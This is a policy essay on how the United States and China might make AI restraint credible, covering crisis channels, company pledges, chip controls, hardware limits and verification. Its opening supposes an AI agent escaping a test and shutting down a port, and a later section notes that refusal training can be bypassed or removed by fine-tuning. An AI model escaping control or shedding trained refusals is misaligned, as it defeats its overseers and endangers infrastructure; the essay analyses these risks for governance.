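The best argument for the dialogue holds even if neither side has good intentions. Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company escapes from a test and shuts down a port in California. American officials have a few hours to decide whether this was an attack. If their Chinese counterparts call, admit the accident and hand over the technical details needed to stop the agent, the Americans can check whether the details work. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, worry that two mistrustful powers could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Even a government that hoped to dominate its rival would not want to fight a war over an accident, especially before it had secured its lead.

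An attacker could also misuse the channel by calling a real attack an accident. The Americans would therefore need to know in advance what information to expect, and how quickly. The Chinese state broadcaster makes much the same demand in its commentary, calling on the two countries to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents they must report, how soon, and what happens if one fails to do so. It warns that the channel will otherwise remain a verbal promise.

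*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie article published just before the Beijing summit, argues that AI itself has given the United States and China more to discuss. American models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. A criminal could use either country's models to attack banks in both.

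In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose that officials and technical experts compare methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating an arms control agreement. They would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models, where neither side is likely to give way. This would make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also remove the subjects on which a rival could learn most about American intentions from a US concession. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the talks next take up a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then compare the other's rules with what the other's companies did.

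## Company pledges and how foreign governments read them

American AI companies and their employees have also promised restraint or asked for it. Their promises may reassure customers and competitors, but foreign governments are harder to reassure because they fear the American state most, and a company can make promises only for itself.

### Promises to stand aside or slow down

OpenAI made the most generous company pledge in its charter of April 2018, before it had a product to sell. It worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system before OpenAI did, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to later agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even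 chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI was still publishing the charter after it reorganised in October 2025, but it appears never to have invoked the clause. By September 2026 it arguably had reason to consider doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race, ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI kept competing, which didn't clearly break the promise. The clause lets OpenAI itself decide whether another project is close enough to the goal and careful enough to deserve help, so even a company that never meant to stand aside could have written it.

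Chinese officials might be more worried if OpenAI kept this promise than if it broke it. If OpenAI let Anthropic use its engineers and data centres, the two companies would stop racing each other, but the American lead over China would probably grow. A Chinese company could qualify for OpenAI's help in principle, though OpenAI does not even offer ChatGPT in China.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) described the companies as "asking to be reined in". But the signatories could not commit their employers, and they did not promise to stop work themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic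 and warned publicly about the speed of AI development. A resignation is good evidence that an employee is afraid, but it does not show what the company or the government would do with a lead in AI.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did commit his company to something. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
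2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own only to giving outside evaluators access. In October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It did not promise to slow down alone. The slowdown depended on other companies and on government support, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

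In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei said Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards these rules and hoped to formalise them. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met, just as OpenAI decides when its charter applies.

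### A slowdown and chip controls in the same essay

In the September essay, Amodei also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Amodei said the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. Shultz (2026) quotes that phrase in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

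Amodei joined the two requests because, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. Those projects might lose control of their AI. Even if they didn't, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones run by AI (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). A longer lead would therefore give American companies more time to spend on safety, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", about as long as Amodei wants.

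This is a coherent argument, but it makes American restraint depend on holding China back. Hajdari cites Stanford's AI Index, which in March 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. With a lead that small, American companies could not slow down for long under Amodei's rule unless China slowed too.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and progress is measured in months of work at today's pace. These invented figures show what could happen over three years:

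| | American progress | Chinese progress | Who is ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 36 months | 36 months | The United States, by 6 months |
| American companies slow by a quarter | 27 months | 36 months | China, by 3 months |
| American companies slow by a quarter, and chip controls halve China's pace | 27 months | 18 months | The United States, by 15 months |

Amodei's ceiling would end the slowdown after two years without chip controls, when the American lead ran out. If the controls were in place, American companies could slow down as promised and still more than double their lead. Amodei expected this kind of result, writing that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if Washington carried them out well, according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

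An American government that wanted to dominate China would welcome that outcome, since it would gain safer AI and a bigger lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This makes the plan easier to win support for in Washington, but Chinese officials looking for a sacrifice that would make the pledge credible would see that, by Amodei's account, the United States would be giving up very little.

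### Beijing's answer

On 14 September, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" and called for "open and inclusive development of AI". In the statement as Chen (2026) reported it in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, he did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

The state-run Global Times was much blunter. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times also argued that shutting China out would make people more likely to lose control of AI, so it accepted at least part of Amodei's warning.

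Several Chinese experts told the Global Times that business interests explained the essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company raises its valuation and political importance by describing its technology as decisive for national security. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that any company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

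A state newspaper chose these comments, so they are better evidence of the message China wanted to send than of what Chinese experts think in private. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) offers less filtered evidence. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and most replies on Chinese technology forums supported him. Liu also gave much the same reason as Amodei for continuing to work on AI that he expected to match his own skills within a year. If he stopped, "other companies' models would develop all the same".

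Zhang thinks Chinese analysts pay too much attention to balance sheets and underestimate how sincerely Amodei believes that democracies must lead in AI. That seems right, but Amodei's sincerity is unlikely to comfort Beijing. A company that only wanted money might drop its support for chip controls if it could profit from selling to China, while one acting on principle probably wouldn't.

Even without the chip request, the essay might not have won China over. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. That objection would apply even to a slowdown without chip controls. But the chip request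 let Chinese officials dismiss the essay without saying what they would do if American companies slowed down.

It also gave China little reason to reciprocate. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. That threat works only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing. Under Amodei's plan, the chip controls would stay even while the two countries negotiated over safety. ABC News reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like on those terms.

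Bauschard worries that China might do something worse than refuse. He warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that considered whether Beijing might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. The lead that Amodei wants as a safety margin could therefore make preventive action more likely.

Beijing's suspicions probably grew in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to chips, much as Amodei had asked. At the time, he was still outlining a law to slow American companies down. The new rules followed a spying scandal, so his essay may have had no influence on them. But a Chinese official comparing the essay with American policy would have seen that the United States had made progress on containing China and had not required its own companies to slow down.

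### Who decides what American AI does

Even if Anthropic had promised to slow down alone and had not mentioned China, a foreign government might have asked whether the company had the authority to make that promise. In the AlphaGo case that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind as an extension of the American state, even though it was a London company and had reportedly made its owner, Google, agree in 2014 to keep its technology out of military use.

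Later events partly justified foreign governments' doubts about company pledges. Google publicly promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. Americans also blur the line between company and state when they look at China. Amodei, for example, calls the Chinese competition "CCP-associated projects", meaning projects connected to the Chinese Communist Party.

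A well-informed rival could accept that a company was independent and still be afraid, because the Pentagon can buy what the company builds and the two might develop closer ties.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how much a company's limits can restrain the state. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials refused any restrictions. They threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. In early 2026 they declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

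Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

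The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A foreign government would want Anthropic to have that ability. If the company could stop Claude from helping to attack China's power grid, China would have some reason to believe its promise not to allow such an attack. But the Pentagon can respond by buying from a company that won't interfere. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, although it said its contract included similar limits.

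Anthropic's limits would not have protected China much anyway. They covered surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose their own targets, but left the armed forces free to use Claude against foreigners in many other ways. Shultz notes that Anthropic has supported American operations against Iran, and that in June Amodei said he had no idea whether Claude had played a role in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A company that doesn't know how its military customers have used its model can hardly make promises to foreigners about future use.

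The dispute counts against the simplest version of the Chinese view, that Anthropic is an arm of the state, since an arm of the state would not have sued the government. A careful analyst in Beijing could conclude that Anthropic is independent of the government but can't restrain it.

### What lost revenue proves

By refusing, Anthropic lost military business that a company interested only in revenue would have kept, and it risked losing other customers who work for the Pentagon. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. By the logic of costly signals, such losses should make the company's other promises more believable.

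Karpf gives a reason for caution. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in September and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Rules that slow every company help the leader stay in front, so Anthropic gives up less by supporting them than a company trying to catch up would. It would give up far more by slowing down alone, especially just before a share sale, when investors are looking for growth. If Anthropic did slow down alone, outsiders would have strong evidence that it meant what it said about safety.

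But some sacrifices send a foreign government the opposite message. In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This showed Beijing that Anthropic was willing to lose money to keep its technology from China.

A company's sacrifice can make its government look more aggressive to a rival. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the American government is restrained. She also thinks a restrained government would have a 30 per cent chance of punishing a company for limiting military use of its AI, and an aggressive government a 60 per cent chance. When the American government punishes Anthropic, her estimate that it is restrained should fall to 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Anthropic could prove its own sincerity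 while making China more afraid of the United States.

### What a foreign government could check

Anthropic's outside evaluators are the most promising place to start, because a company that planned to break its safety promises would risk exposure by letting them in. But Chinese officials have no particular reason to trust an American non-profit, and they can't know what Anthropic has removed from the evaluation reports. The company could add evaluators from a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, and let them state publicly what kind of information each redaction concerned. The American government might object to foreigners inside a leading laboratory, and China would learn from that objection how much freedom the company had.

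A company could also promise to give six months' notice before weakening any of its limits. If Google had made this promise in 2018, foreign governments would have had six months to respond before Google allowed work on weapons. The evaluators could check that the company kept to its limits during the notice period.

A company that promised to slow down could publish its schedule of large training runs and the computing power each would use. Outsiders could compare that schedule with the company's chip orders, its electricity use and, once it was publicly traded, its reports to investors. Because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors about their spending, a foreign government would have more reason to believe those reports than a blog post. The spending figures would not prove that the company was using its chips as promised, but a large undisclosed expansion would be hard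 to explain.

Amodei could also change what he asks of Washington by offering to support the sale of some advanced chips to Chinese companies that accepted the same kind of evaluators as Anthropic. Chinese officials could check whether he made that case to Congress, and Anthropic would be helping its competitors if he succeeded. Washington might still refuse to allow the sales. None of these measures would show what the armed forces do with a model on a classified network, which even the company may be unable to see.

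## Actions that could back the words

A company can't show foreigners what the armed forces do with its models, but the government can restrict those forces or let outsiders check what they do. Patell and Guest list measures the United States could take to support a promise not to use AI to threaten a rival's survival. Some would leave the United States worse off if it broke the promise. Others aim at a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes a hostile use of AI impossible or very hard. A rival certain of such a guarantee would not have to worry about the government's intentions or who won the next election.

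Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough, but think several together might be. Their boldest ideas rely on technology that doesn't exist yet and would require the United States to give up some of its sovereignty. They consider this very unlikely today.

### Teaching AI systems to refuse

AI developers usually write a document, called a model specification or constitution, that defines how their systems should behave, and then train the systems to follow it. The American government could have developers write respect for other states' sovereignty into these documents. A model trained this way should refuse to plan an attack to overthrow a foreign government, even if a general asked for one.

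The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, so an insincere government would give up little by repeating the promise in a model specification. It would give up more if the rule were hard to remove. Patell and Guest suggest a public procedure for changing the specification, audits, and strict limits on who can use a version without the rule. An official who wanted such a version would have to involve more people and would leave evidence. But the Pentagon would have to accept a much broader limit than the ones it refused in its dispute with Anthropic.

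Foreigners could read the specification and test publicly sold models, but they could not test models on classified networks. Even an honest government could not guarantee that its models would follow the specification. Users keep finding ways to make models do things their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

A full foreclosure guarantee would require the government to ensure that its AI systems either could not help dominate a rival or would always refuse to. Removing the ability would mean giving up a great deal, because a system that can invent new materials and medicines can probably help invent weapons too. A system that always refused might still help build a successor that didn't. Developers could try to make each generation pass this refusal on to the next, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. The same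 method could also lock in a badly chosen principle and stop people from correcting it.

### Chips with built-in limits

A government could also restrict its AI through the chips it runs on. In a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. It could count the chip's calculations and stop the chip at an agreed limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another design that scatters 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a valid licence before letting the chip work. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

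If two rivals had to sign each other's licences, an aggressive government would risk losing much of its AI as soon as it attacked. It could avoid this by breaking open the cases or using older chips without such limits. Inspectors could check a sample of chips for broken seals. Ansari argues that making tampering evident is a more realistic goal than making it impossible.

A chip can count calculations much more easily than it can identify their purpose, so the hardware might not be able to tell vaccine research from germ weapons research. Each government would also worry that the other had hidden something in the design. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

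Hardware of this kind also takes a long time to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years for it to become widespread enough. If development started at the end of 2026, metering would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips without the limits.

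### Laws on first strikes and secret programmes

American presidents often use force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and normally to stop after 60 days if Congress has not approved. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities, and in 2025 the Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran. A first strike with AI, meaning a surprise attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, could be over before either deadline.

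Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it, or obtain its consent, before any such strike. The law would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI agents. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. If AI agents crippled a country's power and communications in an afternoon, the president's lawyers could argue that the operation met neither condition.

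Secrecy rules leave other gaps. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes delay even that. For some of the most secret weapons programmes, the defence secretary can restrict information to a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exception for weapons developed with AI and tightening the rules on covert action. They also want the Pentagon to declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

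An aggressive president would then have to persuade or deceive many more people, any of whom might leak the plan. Foreigners could read the law and see whether presidents obeyed it in smaller conflicts, though they would not hear the secret briefings. But Congress might support the attack, since many voters don't mind a leader who is too tough on an adversary. China could hardly offer a similar assurance, because its legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party's leaders.

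### Computing power as a hostage

A government could give a third country something valuable that it would lose if it broke its promise. Money would be a poor choice if the government expected AI to make it far richer. The government would also want the money back eventually, and could attack the day after it was repaid. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which a government could leave abroad indefinitely while using them over the internet. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the government attacked its rival.

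Depositing money abroad as a guarantee might not make a pledge of restraint believable, even if the deposit equals a full year of the country's present income. Suppose country A has a national income of 100, which its leaders expect AI to raise to 1,000, and an aggressive government would then value dominating its rival at 300. If A had deposited 100 in a foreign bank, it would forfeit that money by attacking but still come out 200 ahead.

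Chips would hold their value better because the new economy would run on them. Suppose 900 of the future 1,000 depends on A's chips, and losing a tenth of them would cost A a tenth of that 900 each year until it replaced them. The share of its chips that A must keep abroad to gain nothing by attacking then depends on how fast it can replace them.

| Time A needs to replace the lost chips | Share of its chips that A must keep abroad |
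|---|---|
| Two years | 17% |
| One year | 33% |
| Six months | 67% |
| Three months | Even all of them would not be enough |

These invented figures are probably too low, because A would shut down its least valuable computing first. AI might also speed up the building of chip factories, which could weaken the penalty A faces for using its lead.

A promise to keep a fixed number of chips abroad would soon mean little. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If A's total grew that fast and A put all its new chips at home, the share held abroad would fall from a third to about 2 per cent in two years. A would therefore have to promise a share of its chips instead, and keep adding chips abroad to maintain it.

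That could be a lot of hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a worldwide total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If A owned 15 million of them, a third would be 5 million. If those chips used as much power each as chips in an H100 data centre, they would need about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Few neutral countries could spare that much.

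The rival could easily confirm that the chips were there, but it would also have to believe that the host would act against a much stronger country. A might try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so A would have to strike both countries at once. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals move computing power to neutral territory gradually and in step, so that neither takes the whole risk first.

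### Weapons that work only in defence

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that new technology might allow weapons that work only in defence, which he called active shields. Such a weapon would stay locked until its sensors detected an attack. The code locks on nuclear weapons are only a partial precedent, because they stop unauthorised people but not the government that owns the weapons.

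The locks would stop an aggressive government from using these weapons in a surprise attack, but this would matter only if it had few others. A rival would have to inspect the weapons, confirm that nobody could remove the locks, and check that the government was not building unlocked replacements, which few armed forces would allow.

The locks would also have to withstand deception by both sides. A government planning a first strike could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and its enemy could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. During negotiations, each would favour rules it secretly knew how to cheat. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction might work better, such as a missile that disables itself in the rival's airspace, because detecting a missile's location is easier than determining who started a war.

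Some purely defensive weapons would still frighten rivals, because a government with enough missile interceptors might attack first by other means and rely on the interceptors to stop the retaliation. A promise to build only defensive weapons would therefore not reassure a nuclear power unless it also limited missile defence.

### Penalties that trigger automatically

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a penalty that no country could veto, which diplomats called the snapback. The UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions, but any participant in the agreement could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member such as Russia could therefore use its veto only to bring the sanctions back.

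The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" clause that could restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which made them less damaging to Iran. The clause also applied only to Iran, so the United States faced no automatic punishment when it abandoned the deal in 2018. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need a penalty that could hurt either country without the other's help.

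Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. No foreign government would have to dare to punish the United States, and an aggressive president would risk losing the country's best military AI in the middle of a war. But to confirm that the switch worked, a rival would have to inspect some of the most secret sites in the United States.

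The switch could also fail to trigger, or trigger falsely. The American government might block the signal that was supposed to trigger it, or build other data centres without the switch. An enemy might forge evidence of an American attack to shut down the data centres, then invade an American ally. Letting officials cancel a false alarm would reduce that risk, but an aggressive government could then cancel a real one. A temporary shutdown would make mistakes less disastrous, but it would also be a weaker penalty.

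### Checking the systems a state declares

Most of these measures depend on verification, which means checking whether a state is doing what it promised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the AI work a state declares is genuine and within the rules, and that the state is doing no undeclared AI work in known or hidden data centres.

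The main difficulty with declared systems is secrecy, since a government won't hand its best model to a rival for testing. Harack and colleagues propose a way round this. While country A trains a model, equipment in its data centre produces short codes (cryptographic commitments) from the data and software in use. The codes don't reveal the contents, but if A later changed the data, it would no longer match them. A then brings the data and software to a neutral data centre that A and its rival B guard together. Computers there check both against the codes and run B's tests, and each side learns only the result. B's tests also stay secret, because A could otherwise train its model to pass them.

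Some of the technology needed to verify such pledges already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on each other's private data without revealing that data. The trial relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the Chinese or American intelligence services. A stronger system would take a few years to build.

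Other methods vary widely in how close they are to use.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying | Largely available now, but Baker and colleagues can't say how well they would work against a loyal workforce |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Usable for commercial models, but not secure enough for state secrets |
| Devices that record the traffic between chips | Perhaps several months of focused work to design and build, according to Harack and colleagues, with more research needed for large-scale use |
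| Power meters and other sensors, compared with the work a state declares | Needs research, including on ways to catch faked records |
| New metering inside chips | Five and a half to eight years until widespread |

Researchers are making progress on the recording devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture the traffic of an AI cluster without relying on processors that both sides trust. But the design is still schematic, and it covers only computers that inspectors already know about.

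Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. For weapons that use AI, they expect verification to remain limited even then, because fuller checks would require armed forces to reveal too much.

### Looking for hidden systems

A government can prove that it has a powerful AI system by showing what the system can do, but proving that it doesn't have one is harder. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. Excellent monitoring of known data centres would therefore achieve little if a state could hide others.

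Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on small buildings. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but perhaps a million would still be unaccounted for.

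The draft treaty banning superintelligence sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for training a new model. Running at half speed, the 100 chips in a shipping container could reach that limit in about eight months. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need just over two days. In 100 days, a government with 100,000 chips could do about a hundred times the computing DeepSeek used to train R1. Inspectors would miss many violations if they relied on satellites alone, so they would also have to count chips as they left the factory and encourage insiders to talk.

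A promise not to use an existing model against others is even harder to check. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A small team using a powerful model to plan a single cyberattack might need far fewer chips, and their electricity use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

### When a precaution alarms the rival

Checks can also reveal too much. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack him. A rival could likewise use a list of data centres to choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where they based their nuclear weapons. For military AI, Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres housed in containers, which inspectors could seal and monitor before the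 armed forces moved them to secret locations.

A promise can reveal a secret even without inspections. If Congress suddenly extended its rules for secret weapons to those invented by AI, Chinese analysts might conclude that the Pentagon had one. Patell and Guest see the same danger in amending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, because new rules for secret programmes would be only weak evidence of a decisive strategic advantage. The Pentagon might just have a new but less powerful weapon.

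But an action meant to reassure a rival may provoke an attack if the rival is already nervous. Suppose, as before, that B would lose 10 by attacking and 100 if A dominated it. B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will gain a decisive lead and a 40 per cent chance that A is aggressive, so its expected loss from waiting is 8 and it holds back. A then passes a law restricting AI weapons. This somewhat reassures B, which lowers its estimate of the chance that A is aggressive to 30 per cent. But B also takes the law as a sign that A is closer to a breakthrough than it had thought, and raises its estimate of the chance of a decisive lead to 40 per cent. Its expected loss from waiting is now 12, so it attacks.

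In a passage quoted by Harack and colleagues, Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that a country known to be close to an irresistible surprise weapon "may have reason to forswear it unilaterally", to keep a frightened enemy from striking first. This advice suits a country whose rivals already know how close it is, but a country whose progress is still secret could alarm its rivals by following it. Such a country would reveal less by adopting the rules early, before it had anything to hide, and by applying them to all new weapons, not just AI.

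## Whether a state gains by renouncing dominance

A renunciation could be entirely believable and still be a bad bargain for the state that made it. The case for making one depends on four premises:

1. Rivals fear that the leading state would use AI to dominate them.
2. That fear makes them more likely to race or to take preventive action.
3. Declarations can reduce the fear.
4. The reduction is worth what the leading state gives up.

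### How frightened is China?

According to Mazarr, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that China's experts do not yet see a grave strategic disadvantage approaching. These experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise describes a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. Mateusz found that the Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and had not clearly said whether it wanted AI that could bring world domination.

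Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees. It quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But the Chinese word translated as "decisive opportunity" (先机) is closer to "head start", and a leader can want a head start without expecting the loser to be conquered.

Chinese leaders could become frightened quickly. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* judged in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew about the American belief in a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. But Chinese progress may make them more confident. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) described a growing perception that China was no longer just catching up.

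The first premise is therefore more convincing as a forecast than as a description of China today. It also suggests a less demanding step than a pledge. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI to a nervous rival. He concedes that the American government has little influence here compared with companies trying to attract investors.

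### The sabotage doctrine

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will fear the outcome enough to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this doctrine mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals might start by secretly corrupting a training run and go on to damage data centres or power supplies if the project continued. A government that expected this would not make the bid. Its rivals would not need to believe any promise of restraint, because they could rely on their own ability to sabotage the project.

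Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman doubted that the threat was credible. They argued, in Mazarr's summary, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the doctrine assumes.

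The RAND researchers also objected that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the doctrine, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think vague thresholds can deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no state has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a race to superintelligence would create most of these dangers even if nobody adopted their doctrine.

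Their reply works better for cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage than for missile strikes. Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
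| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

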